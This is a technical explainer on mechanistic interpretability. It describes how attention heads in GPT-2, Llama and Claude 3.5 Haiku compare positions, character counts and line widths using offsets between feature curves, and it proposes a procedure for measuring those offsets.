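Yedidia argues that the tangent is also more robust than a peak. Token embeddings and other unrelated material leak into the directions that carry position, so a head needs a clear gap between the scores of neighbouring tokens. Suppose the circle has a period of 1,000 tokens. At the top of a cosine wave of height 1, the next token scores 0.00002 less. On the steepest part of a sine wave of the same height, neighbouring scores differ by 0.006, about 300 times as much.

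Even so, the slope gives a fairly blurred attention pattern. L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. If its scores fell by the same amount with each step back, and the current token got no attention, they would have to fall by about 1.1 per token to produce that ratio. Yedidia found the dip at the current token in six heads in layers 1 to 3. His evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from inspecting plots for one small model, but the dip, the trouble with repeated words and the damage from blurring the later helix are consistent with one another.

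GPT-2 may also use tangents to measure the distance between two copies of the same token. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* gives a toy version of the method the model appears to use. Attention heads supply the difference between two points on the curve. Pairs of neurons, each pair assigned to one stretch of the curve, then convert the difference into a distance. Over a short stretch the curve is nearly straight, so the difference is roughly the tangent times the distance. This method needs no rotation either.

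A previous-token head can work without a smooth curve. In the toy model of *Sparse attention 4*, the learned position vectors of three positions have the same sign along one direction, and the previous token's has the opposite sign. The query-key matrix gives higher scores to pairs with opposite signs, so the current token attends to the previous one.

### L4H11 and the heads before it

L4H11 is much more precise than the early heads, giving the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Its raw scores have a bright line one token back, whereas those of the early heads have a dark line at the current token. From the scores alone, L4H11 looks like a textbook counter-shifting head with an offset of −1.

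However, averaging the extended positional embeddings in groups of ten just before L4H11 has little effect on the head, so its precision can't come from rotating that helix. Yedidia proposes that L4H11 combines the signals that messier early heads have written about which token comes before which. By layer 4, the current token already carries information from the previous one, and L4H11 presumably attends to the token that matches that information.

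He tested this by editing attention in layers 0 to 3. At every fifth position, he zeroed the attention to the previous token and left the position vectors unchanged. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, although blurring the position vectors had not. Since he changed only the earlier heads, this is good evidence that L4H11 depends on their output.

Yedidia also tested how L4H11 affects GPT-2's output. Induction heads, which help a model copy repeated text, attend to an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current one, so they need each token to carry information about its predecessor. On one prompt with repeated text, GPT-2 predicted "turtle" with a probability of 99%. When Yedidia redirected L4H11's attention to make "pirate" look like the next word and doubled the head's output, "pirate" rose to 65% and "turtle" fell to 26%. Without the doubling, the probabilities changed little. He suspects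 that later layers also read the early heads' signals directly and can therefore partly compensate for a wrong signal from L4H11.

### A small model in which position vectors are enough

The two-layer, attention-only model that comes with TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, behaves differently. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* analyses two heads in its first layer, which receive no information from earlier heads. The post runs the model once with only the position vectors and once with only the token embeddings.

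With position vectors alone, the previous-token head's scores for a query at position 8 peak at position 7. Positions 6 and 8 have the next-highest scores, which are roughly equal, and the rest are much lower. The peak does not depend on the mask or on a penalty for matching tokens. After the softmax, position 7 gets nearly all the attention.

The second head looks two tokens back. With position vectors alone, it divides its attention as follows:

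| Token | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Two back | about 0.59 |
| One back | 0.28 |
| Three back | about 0.10 |
| All others | very small |

The slope mechanism can't produce this pattern, because with scores that rise toward the current token and a penalty on the current token itself, the previous token would score higher than the one before it. The logarithms of the shares show that the token one back scores about 0.75 below the peak at two back, and the token three back about 1.8 below. A parabola through these three scores peaks about 1.8 tokens back, so the head's offset is close to −2.

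Real inputs blur both peaks. With random tokens included, the previous-token head splits most of its attention between the previous token and the start-of-text marker, and gives about 0.07 to each neighbour of the previous token. The helix also fails at its start, where the position vectors alone don't make the head attend from position 1 to position 0.

These two heads are the best evidence so far that query-key weights can compare positions with a built-in offset. They don't establish that the weights rotate the helix, because a head can have a steady offset without shifting representations exactly along it, and attention shares measured at one position can't distinguish the two cases.

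### Patterns that depend only on distance

Later studies looked for positional behaviour across many heads. Their results are harder to interpret than they look, because a head can produce an attention pattern that depends only on distance without comparing positions.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows how this can happen in GPT-2's first layer. It splits each attention score into six terms, two of which involve only position. One depends on the key's position alone and rises almost steadily with it. The other depends on both the query's and the key's positions and undulates. With the causal mask, both terms favour nearby tokens, and the softmax almost entirely suppresses the undulation. The attention these terms predict for head 7 is similar to what is observed on web text. The prediction is less accurate for head 1 because a strong preference for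 identical tokens dominates.

The rising term has no offset, since it ranks the keys in the same order for every query. But if the score rises by a constant a with each position, and the mask removes every token after the attending one, the token m steps back gets a weight proportional to e^(−am), which doesn't depend on absolute position. The attention pattern therefore moves along the text with the attending token, as it would if the head measured distances.

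This affects how to read *Positional kernels of attention heads*, which approximates each key in GPT-2 Small as a position part plus a content part. The approximation typically moves only about 5% of a head's attention. Applying the softmax to the position part of the scores gives the head's positional kernel, the attention pattern the head would have if content made no difference. First-layer kernels are sharply local, slowly decaying or nearly uniform. They depend only weakly on the query token and often keep their shape as the attending position changes. A rotation would produce a stable shape, but so would a simple upward slope.

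Thornton's commutator test has the same limitation. For each head it averages the attention matrix over several texts and makes it symmetric, giving a matrix R. If π is the matrix that moves every position a fixed number of places along, wrapping round at the end, the commutator is

πR − Rπ

It is zero when R depends only on the distance between positions around the loop. Thornton averages its size over all shifts and divides the average by the value for a random matrix. Heads with a ratio below 0.5 count as positional, and those above 0.9 count as content heads. GPT-2 Small has 7 positional heads, 124 content heads and 13 in between.

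He then replaced the positional heads' attention with fixed patterns that depend only on distance. Doing this to the six clearest heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.3%, and adding the seventh brought the increase to 2.5%. Giving seven content heads uniform attention raised it by 89%. Part of that difference arises because uniform attention is a crude substitute, since replacing the same content heads' attention with its own average did no harm. The number of positional heads varies between three and seven depending on the texts and their length, though L0H1 always qualifies.

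L4H11 is one of the seven. The test is correct that its attention follows a fixed pattern of distances, but Yedidia's experiments indicate that it gets this pattern from signals left by earlier heads. A classification based only on attention patterns can't show how a head produces them.

GPT-2's helix is now mostly of historical interest. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, notes that modern models don't add position vectors to the residual stream. Most use rotary encodings (RoPE) instead, which Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, describe as among the most popular. With these, a head can favour a particular distance without reading a position curve. Thornton still found ten positional heads among the 208 heads of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and replacing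 all ten with fixed patterns left perplexity essentially unchanged. Rotary encodings handle only token position, so heads still have to read curves in the residual stream to compare other quantities, such as character counts.

### Months on a circle, sums in base ten

A model can store a quantity on a curve that permits a shift without ever performing it. The clearest example is months and weekdays, which many language models place on circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) asked models which day or month comes a given interval after another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well on months and reasonably on weekdays. GPT-2 also has the circles, but its accuracy was trivial.

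Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Rotating the circle of months by half a turn would also give February, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model is using the circle.

To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues first searched for small subspaces in which replacing one prompt's activations with another's changes the answer predictably. At the last token of the question, the starting month and the interval are separately present just before layer 18's feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. The answer is present just after that block. A circle of answers is not reliably detectable at that token until layers 22 to 25, which is too late for it to be how the model combines the month and the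 interval.

They then copied activations between ordinary sums and questions about months. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer February, and activations from the August question made it complete a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of the transfers from months to sums gave the predicted number, counting answers that were 100 too high. The most telling result is that the model gave different numbers after transfers for the sums 9 and 21, which both correspond to September. A rotation around a circle of twelve months would have put both at the same point.

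Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, do most of the addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons use circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each period, their outputs add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum. These circles are those of base-ten numbers, and looking at the months alone would not have revealed them.

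Neurons do the addition in this case, so it doesn't show how often attention heads shift the curves they read. Feucht and colleagues also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. They did not test questions such as which month comes four months before July, or how many months separate July from September. The second question requires comparing two stored values, which is closer to what a shifting head would do.

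## Boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Breaking lines at a fixed width requires a model to compare two stored quantities. Training data contains a lot of text with hard line breaks, such as source code, email archives, chat logs and court rulings, and even very small models learn where the breaks go. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that sorted the skills of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model into clusters and found line breaking among the top 400. They trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku does the task, from the first layer to the predicted newline. The heads that make the comparison, which they call boundary heads, are the best-documented shifting heads in a language model.

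### The line-breaking task

To place a newline correctly, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the maximum line width and the length of the next word. The input doesn't label tokens with their length or mark the margin.

The main example in the study is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line is 42 characters long and ends with "called". The natural next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the line should break before it, and the model gives a newline a probability of 0.79.

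The model also has to infer the width. Each break gives a lower bound, because the line fitted, and an upper bound, because the next word did not. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate their data with the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. Its first four lines allow the following widths:

| Line | Length | Next word | Possible widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | fathers | 34 to 41 |
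| 2 | 40 | a | 40 to 41 |
| 3 | 39 | dedicated | 39 to 48 |
| 4 | 37 | men | 37 to 40 |

No single line settles the width, but the four together leave only 40.

Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count curve in prose rewrapped to widths of every multiple of 5 from 15 to 150 characters, with breaks only between words. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. Even a model that counted perfectly would make some mistakes, because it can be wrong about the next word.

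### A count on every token and a width on every newline

The character count at a token includes the token's own characters. The count's feature curve is the six-dimensional curve described earlier, and ten sparse features cover overlapping stretches of it.

The model doesn't represent the count completely separately from the width. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that are all active at counts of roughly 20 to 45. One is active whatever the width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active on lines that are about to end. The third feature already reflects a comparison between count and width, so what looks like a representation of the count alone also contains some information about whether the line is about to end.

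Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. Their outputs affect the count about four times as much as those of the feed-forward blocks. The heads start from the length of each token, which the token embeddings represent on a roughly circular curve for lengths of 1 to 14 characters.

At the start of each line, a counting head in layer 0 attends only to the previous newline. After a certain number of tokens, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens instead. The attention still on the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains, and so its length in characters, since an average token has about four.

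Head L0H1, for instance, attends to the newline for about four tokens. During this time, it writes towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the newline, it writes towards a count of about 40, which corresponds to eight tokens of five characters. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long. When it attends only partly to the newline, its output is a mixture of the two cases.

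Other heads make the switch at different points in the line. Each layer 0 head writes almost along a single direction, but the directions differ, so the sum of their outputs forms a curve. The five most important heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97. The layer 1 heads work similarly, but they can also use the estimate from layer 0.

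These counting heads specialise in different distances. They respond to the number of tokens since the newline and to the length of those tokens. Neither response requires comparing one character count with another, so these are not shifting heads.

The newline tokens carry the second quantity, line width. A family of sparse features there responds to the number of characters between consecutive newlines, and the features divide up the range of widths much as the count features divide up the range of counts. The model seems to compute the width with a similar counting method but a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the heads differ because using the previous newline as an attention sink has to work differently when the current token is itself a newline.

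The count is at the token the model is reading, and the width is at an earlier newline. Because they are at different tokens, only attention can bring them together, with the count on the query side and the width on the key side.

### How the head makes the comparison

To find the boundary heads, Gurnee and colleagues started with an attribution graph rather than a search through the weights. The graph shows which sparse features influence which others on a particular prompt. On the "aluminum" prompt, it led them to a head that activates features for an approaching line end. Query-key attributions, which break a head's score down into pairs of features, were largest for the features representing a count of 35 to 50 characters at the current token and a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

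They then trained 150 probes for line width, one per value, to go with the 150 for character count. They multiplied the count probes by the head's W_Q and the width probes by its W_K, and measured the cosine similarity of every pair. Gurnee and colleagues report three results:

- In the residual stream, before the head's weights act, the probe for each count is most similar to the probe for the same width. The similarity is weak, with a maximum of about 0.25.
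- After the boundary head's weights, each count is most similar to a slightly larger width, and the maximum is close to 1.
- After the weights of a randomly chosen head in the same layer, there is almost no pattern.

The head therefore maps one curve onto the other and also shifts representations along it. The random-head control shows that not every projection into so few dimensions lines the curves up. The value close to 1 matters less than the position of the peak, because an equivalent pair of W_Q and W_K could give different cosines but the same attention scores.

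If the offset is 5, the newline matches best at a character count of 45 in text wrapped at 50 characters, and at 95 in text wrapped at 100. The same weights work for both widths, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for each. Gurnee and colleagues say the method should also work for other separators, such as double newlines or the vertical bars in tables. The query-key weights handle the distance, while the OV circuit can copy the separator's type.

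The similarity map compares one width with another, but most documents have only one width. What a boundary head actually has to settle is whether the newline outscores the other tokens in the text. With a single newline whose score is s, its share of the attention is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − s))

where θ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores. If s is 3 above θ, the newline gets 95% of the attention. If the two are equal it gets 50%, and if s is 3 below θ it gets 5%. As the line fills up, s rises towards its peak and the newline takes over from whatever the head attended to before.

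The probes for count and width don't determine θ, which depends on everything else in the text. The map from the weights can therefore predict roughly where attention to the newline should be highest, but not how high it gets or how quickly it falls away. To measure these, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model and recorded each head's attention to the newline at different numbers of characters remaining (the width minus the count), for values below 40. Attention peaks as the line end approaches, at a different distance for each boundary head, which is consistent with the map from the weights.

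### Why one head is not enough

When a head's attention to the newline peaks at one distance and is lower on both sides, two different distances can produce the same attention. Head 0 of the three boundary heads that Gurnee and colleagues examine most closely gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. A model with only this head could not distinguish a line with room for one short word from a line with room for three.

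The reason lies in how attention combines information. Suppose the head divides its attention between the newline, from which it writes a vector u, and a resting token, from which it writes w. If the newline's share is a, the output is

a u + (1 − a) w = w + a (u − w)

This point lies on the straight line between w and u for every value of a. As the line of text fills up, the output moves out along that straight line and then back. More generally, a head can only mix what the attended tokens already contain, so it can't add much curvature. The measured outputs of the individual boundary heads are indeed almost one-dimensional.

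The solution is to use several heads with different offsets. Gurnee and colleagues report the ranges in which each head's output changes most:

| Characters remaining | Heads whose output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | head 0 |
| 5 to 10 | heads 0 and 2 |
| 10 to 15 | heads 1 and 2 |
| 15 to 20 | heads 0 and 1 |

A head is most informative on the slopes of its response, where its output changes, rather than at the peak. Head 0's output changes little between 10 and 15 characters, as it would near the peak of its response, but the outputs of heads 1 and 2 both change there. Together, the three heads cover the range from 0 to 20 characters.

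The heads' different output directions matter as much as their different peaks. Suppose two heads write at right angles to each other. With 5 characters remaining, the first writes 0.5 and the second writes 0.1. With 17 remaining, the first again writes 0.5, but the second writes 0.8. The first head's output alone doesn't distinguish the two distances, but the points (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.8) are far apart.

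The summed output of the three heads traces a curve in two dimensions, with points evenly spaced across the range of characters remaining. These two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. This range is much shorter than that of the character count, which is probably why two dimensions are enough here while the character count needs six.

Gurnee and colleagues say that after finding the first boundary head, they predicted that others had to exist to supply the curvature, and then found them. This is modest support for the geometric account, because a list of active features would not have led to that prediction as directly. They compare the arrangement to stereoscopic vision but note that the comparison is loose. Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three with similar relative offsets, and several layers contain such a set.

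### From characters remaining to a newline

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate features that don't depend on the length of the next word. Some later features are active only when the next word is too long for the line, and others only when it just fits. On the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature in the attribution graph is one that is active when the word is too long, and its two largest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching line end. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of next token, up to 15. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so adding a vector from each puts every combination at a different point, and a flat boundary separates the combinations in which the word fits from those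 in which it doesn't. Both numbers are at the same token by then, so no head has to compare them. On real text, this boundary predicts newlines with an AUC of 0.91, which means that it ranks a random position where a newline follows above a random position where none does 91% of the time. The remaining errors come partly from using only three dimensions and partly from the model's mistakes about the next word.

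### What the causal tests establish

The evidence described so far comes from observing the model. Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on two of its representations, the character count and the number of characters remaining.

For the count, Gurnee and colleagues first set the activations at one early layer to zero along the top principal components of the 150 average vectors, and compared the effect with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the count subspace greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a newline, and had little effect otherwise. This selectivity matters because other features could share the same directions, and removing them would then have harmed other predictions too. They argue that sharing is less likely here than usual, since the count is active at almost every token.

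They then changed the count on the "aluminum" prompt without removing it. If μ_c is the average activation over all tokens with count c, the edited activation is

a_patched = a_original − μ_original + μ_c

The edit replaces the contribution of the true count, 42, with that of another count and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the last two tokens, "also" and "called", at three adjacent early layers. They set the count at "also" six characters below the count at "called" to keep the two consistent. With a line width of 50 and a word that needs ten characters, the line should break for counts above 40 and continue otherwise. Replacing either the full average vector or only the part in the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line.

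They repeated both experiments on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining. As before, removing the subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. Substituting the average for a different number of characters remaining, this time only at the last token, made the model more or less likely to predict a newline on the "aluminum" prompt.

The ablations show that the model needs the two subspaces for newlines and for little else. The substitutions also rule out the explanation that any disturbance in these subspaces would spoil the output, because they move the prediction by changing the value of the number. However, the substitutions were done on one prompt, while the ablations cover many tokens.

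The tests intervene on the count, which is an input to the boundary heads, and on the number of characters remaining, which their outputs represent. Neither kind of test isolates the comparison itself, so they don't establish that the query-key weights of these heads carry it out. Other heads or feed-forward blocks could also write to the two-dimensional subspace, and ablating the subspace would remove their contributions too.

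Gurnee and colleagues report no experiment in which they edit a boundary head's query-key matrix or switch off a boundary head. Their only other intervention, inserting the characters "@@" into a prompt, disturbs the heads that do the counting. The evidence for the twist is therefore the agreement between three observations: the offset in the weights, the distances at which the heads attend to the newline, and the path through the attribution graph. These observations would be unlikely to agree if the account were wrong, so it is probably right, but their agreement is a different kind of evidence from an intervention.

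A direct test would change only the offset. A researcher could edit the part of W_QK that connects the count subspace with the width subspace so that it shifts five characters further, leaving the OV circuit unchanged. The head's attention to the newline should then peak when five more characters remain than before. The researcher would measure the attention pattern first, because several layers have their own sets of boundary heads, which could hide the effect of one edited head on the final prediction.

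### The count in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't check these results directly. They can look for the same representations in open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested models from five families. Their measure was how often a newline was the model's top prediction where one belonged:

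| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (all sizes) | 12% to 20% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% |

The largest GPT-2 has more than three times as many parameters as Pythia 410M but does far worse, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data matters more, in particular how much formatted text it contains.

The better models have smooth count curves. In Llama 3.1 8B, three principal components hold 97% of the variance of the average vectors, so its curve takes up fewer dimensions than Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which needs six for 95%. The count is also easiest to read at a somewhat later layer, which was layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and never one of the first two in any model tested.

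In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) confirm that Llama 3.1 8B uses this curve. The model broke lines an average of 13.5 characters away from the right place. Removing the top three components of the count at layer 5 sharply increased the error at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. This reproduces Gurnee and colleagues' count ablation in a model that anyone can examine.

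Their other results suggest that a good count curve is not enough. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned the model to move its count curve closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to put newlines, and the error fell to 7.3 characters. When they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error barely changed, from 13.5 to 12.9. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed something outside the three dimensions it targeted, and copying activations from later layers recovered much of the gain. The experiments don't identify what changed, which could be the width, the comparison or something else that the later layers use.

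Neither of these studies examines the heads that compare the count with the width. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the same geometry of keys and queries in heads of Llama 3.1 70B.

### What remains open

The largest gap in the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is that it doesn't explain how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. Gurnee and colleagues mention two possibilities but test neither. The model could take the maximum of all line lengths so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

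For the four lines of the Gettysburg Address above, the maximum line length is 40, which is the correct width, while the plain average is 37.5. The maximum never underestimates the width once one line has filled up, but a single overlong line, such as one with an unbreakable web address, would make it too high for the rest of the document. The average recovers from such a line but is almost always too low, because most lines stop short of the limit. If it is about three characters too low, boundary heads could compensate with an offset three characters smaller. A head's offset therefore depends on which quantity the model uses as the width, and the offset measured against the length of the last line may differ from the offset measured against the true limit.

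The boundary heads might do part of the combining themselves, since a head can spread its attention over several newlines, each with its own width. Gurnee and colleagues don't examine how the heads divide their attention among newlines with different widths.

Results from Llama 3.1 8B suggest that inferring the width is a large part of the difficulty. Todd and colleagues found an average error of 32.9 characters when the model had only one to three earlier lines, more than twice the overall average. The character count doesn't depend on how many lines came before, so it seems unlikely to be the main cause of this error.

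Gurnee and colleagues also leave open how the model handles uncertainty in its own count, and how it adapts when the width changes partway through a document. Their account of the final decision is simplest when the next word is a single token and the model is sure of it. The model must do something more when the next word has several tokens, or when several words of different lengths are plausible. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't appear to take the probability of every word that is too long and give it to the newline, because its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without newlines.

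## Telling aligning, shifting and counter-shifting heads apart

A boundary head has a positive offset if it attends most to the newline shortly before the line is full. Other heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku read the same two curves but behave differently. In the appendix "Geometry of Twisting", Gurnee and colleagues compare an aligning head, a shifting head and a counter-shifting head.

### Three displays of the same heads

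All three displays start from the 150 count probes multiplied by W_Q and the 150 width probes multiplied by W_K.

The simplest display is the offset map of cosine similarities, with one cell for each pair of count and width. An aligning head has a bright band along the diagonal. A shifting head's band lies on the side where the width exceeds the count, and a counter-shifting head's lies on the other side. For the boundary heads in their main analysis, Gurnee and colleagues also mark the highest cell in each row and average these cells' distances from the diagonal to get one offset per head. For the three heads in the appendix, they give the direction of each shift but not its size. The scale can be roughly estimated from one boundary head, which produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining and so peaks at about 11 if its response is symmetrical.

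The next display uses a singular value decomposition, which finds a shared set of axes for all 300 vectors. Each vector has a coordinate, or loading, on each axis, and plotting the loadings against the count or width gives two waves per axis. For a head that slides a circle by d, the loadings on one axis are

count i: cos(ω(i + d))
width k: cos(ωk)

The count's wave is therefore the width's wave moved d characters to the left, or to the right if d is negative. Flipping the sign of an axis turns both waves upside down but doesn't change the distance between them.

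The loadings also show whether the head shifts every circle by the same number of characters, which the offset map doesn't. Suppose the curve consists of three circles, the slowest with a period of 200 characters, and the head shifts by 6 characters. The waves should then be out of step by 10.8 degrees on the slowest circle, 21.6 on the next and 32.4 on the fastest, each equal to 6 characters. If the slow wave moved by 6 characters and the fast one by 12, the offset map could still have a single band, but the head would not be sliding the curve along itself.

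The last display plots both sets of vectors on their first three principal components, where one head keeps the curves aligned and the others twist them clockwise or counterclockwise. The sign of each component is arbitrary, and flipping one reverses the apparent direction of a twist. Sinii and Balagansky found that the count curve turns counterclockwise in the first two components in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but clockwise in Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2, and they conclude that the direction depends on the model. Because the signs are arbitrary, this comparison doesn't establish a difference between the models. It is safer to pick a count, such as 50, find the nearest point on the width curve and check whether its width is above or below 50. Flipping an axis doesn't change which point is nearest, so it doesn't affect the result.

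The random head that Gurnee and colleagues used as a control had almost no band in its map. A single head is a limited control, though, because it doesn't show how often other heads in the layer have weaker bands.

### What the counter-shifting head might be for

Gurnee and colleagues don't explain the purpose of the head that matches counts with smaller widths. The caption in the archival version calls all three "boundary detection heads", but matching the current line with a shorter one seems a strange way to detect a boundary.

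Lines in wrapped prose vary in length, so the current line is often longer than the previous one. In the Gettysburg example, the first line has 34 characters and the second has 40. A counter-shifting head would respond most strongly in the last few characters of the second line, where the character count exceeds the first line's length.

The other explanation is that the head's peak matters less than its slope. A head with an offset of −6 peaks when −6 characters remain, which never happens on a line that is no longer than the previous one. As such a line fills up, the head's attention to the newline would only rise, so its output would distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, which a head that peaks between them can't do. Both explanations predict how attention changes with the number of characters remaining, so recording this head's attention on wrapped text would help decide between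 them.

### A procedure for any head

The same comparison works for any head that might read two quantities, as long as a researcher can label both. The steps below are for count and width.

1. Rewrap the same prose at many widths and run the model on it. Record the vectors that enter the head's layer, after the layer's normalisation step.
2. For each count i, average the vectors at all tokens with that count. For each width k, average the vectors at the newlines that end a line of that length.
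3. Subtract the mean of the count averages from each count average, and the mean of the width averages from each width average.
4. Multiply the count vectors by W_Q and the width vectors by W_K.
5. Compute the offset map twice, once with raw dot products and once with cosines.
6. In each row, find the width k with the highest value. The row's offset is k − i.
7. Leave out the rows near both ends, then report the mean offset, its standard deviation (the spread) and the slope of a straight line fitted to the offsets against i.
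8. Repeat this for every other head in the layer, and again with shuffled labels.
9. Check that the head's attention on text peaks at the difference that the map predicts.

The variety of widths in step 1 is essential. Sinii and Balagansky provide public code for finding the count curve in open models, but they wrapped every document at 150 characters. At a single width, the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to 150, so the measured curve could represent either. A single width also leaves almost no variation from which to build a key curve. Their results still suggest looking at heads around or after the layers where the count was easiest to read, which were layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and layer 11 in Gemma 2 9B. They also treat any token that contains a line break as a newline, which matters because some tokenizers merge line breaks with spaces or other characters.

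In step 4, several heads may share one W_K. Dunefsky and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 70B has one set of keys for every eight query heads. Any difference in offset between heads that share a W_K must come from their W_Q.

The slope indicates how the peak moves with the count. At a slope of 0, the best width rises by one character for each character added to the count. At −1, the best width doesn't depend on the count, and a positive slope means that the offset grows with the count. If the two quantities have different units, the slope mostly reflects the conversion between them. With a query in tokens, a key in characters and four characters per token, even a perfectly aligning head would have a slope of 3. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared lengths across kinds of prompt, they likewise fitted straight lines to the best matches and treated the slope as a conversion rate. The lines fitted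 well (r² between 0.93 and 0.97).

### A constructed example

This example uses invented data. Counts and widths run from 1 to 150 and lie on the same three circles with a period of 200. Three heads rotate the count curve by +6, 0 and −6 characters.

A fourth head reads a dilated curve, on which the angle is proportional to log(n + 50) instead of n, where n is the count or width. Its weights add log 1.05 to the logarithm, so its score peaks where

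k + 50 = 1.05 (i + 50), or k = 1.05i + 2.5

This head's offset should be about 3.5 at a count of 20, 6 at 70 and 8.5 at 120. Widths are whole numbers, so each row's measured peak is the nearest available width.

| Head | Mean, all rows | Spread | Slope | Mean, rows 11 to 140 | Spread | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 5.86 | 0.77 | −0.005 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | −5.86 | 0.77 | −0.005 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
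| Dilated | 5.95 | 2.1 | 0.036 | 6.28 | 1.9 | 0.050 |

The head with a constant shift of +6 and the dilated head have almost the same mean offset over all rows. Only the spread and the slope distinguish them. The mean also describes most of the dilated head's rows poorly, since the measured offset is 6 only for counts from 60 to 79.

When all rows are included, the constant shifts look slightly too small because some of the best widths lie beyond the ends of the range. Leaving out ten rows at each end solves this. Choosing the margin in advance is better than removing whichever rows look wrong.

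Shuffling the width labels produces offsets with a mean near 0, a spread of about 57 and a slope of about −1. A head that prefers a width of 75 at every count has a mean of −0.5, a spread of 37.5 and a slope of −1. Both would count as aligning if the mean were the only test. A head should therefore count as aligning only if its offsets have a mean near 0, a small spread and a slope near 0.

Reordering the finished averages, as in this example, tests whether the band in the map depends on the order of the values. Shuffling the labels on individual tokens before averaging instead tests whether the averages contain the quantity at all. Shuffling the labels makes all the averages nearly the same, so what remains after centring is mostly noise.

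Real maps are noisier than these. On the three circles, the score is only 0.2% lower one character away from the peak and 0.9% lower two characters away, so noise of 1% can move a row's peak by two characters. Averaging the map over all cells with the same k − i and finding the peak of the resulting profile reduces this jitter, but it blurs the result for a dilated curve. Resampling whole documents and repeating the analysis gives a better estimate of the uncertainty than treating the rows as independent measurements, because the curves are smooth and neighbouring rows therefore share most of their errors.

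### Offsets that come from the ends of the range

The ends of the range can create an apparent offset as well as shrink a real one. Suppose a researcher measures an aligning head with counts from 1 to 150 but widths only from 40 to 150. Every count below 40 then has its best match at 40, so a count of 10 appears to have an offset of +30. The mean over all rows is +5.2, although the head doesn't shift anything. To avoid this, the researcher can use only counts whose possible matches, on both sides, lie well within the range of widths.

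A curve that nearly closes into a loop causes a different problem, because a few rows can distort the mean offset. Sinii and Balagansky fitted the angle of the count curve in the first two principal components and found a period of about 155 characters in the three stronger models they analysed. Their counts run up to about 150, so the two ends almost meet in those dimensions. If a head read only a loop with this period and shifted by −6, its score for a count of 1 would peak at −5, which is the same point on the loop as 150, so the apparent offset would be +149. The counts 2 and 3 would also match 150 best, and these three rows alone would move the mean over all rows from −5.86 to −2.88. Further components may keep the ends apart in a real model. Inspecting the rows or reporting the median as well as the mean would reveal the problem if it occurred.

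The averages for high counts may also be less reliable because they come from fewer tokens, all in wide lines. This could bend the top of the curve and produce an offset there unrelated to the count. Repeating the analysis on wide lines alone and comparing the results would test for this.

### Probe vectors or mean activations

The procedure above uses mean activations, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used probe vectors for their offset maps. The two can give different results, because a direction that is good for reading a quantity may not be the direction in which the model writes it.

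Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream contains s + u, where s depends on the count and u is an unrelated fluctuation. A second coordinate contains only u. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers s best, so the probe vector is (1, −1). But when the count changes, the average activation moves along (1, 0). A head that reads only the second coordinate gets no information about the count, yet multiplying the probe by its W_Q gives a strong response. A map built from probes could therefore show a band for a head that can't detect the count.

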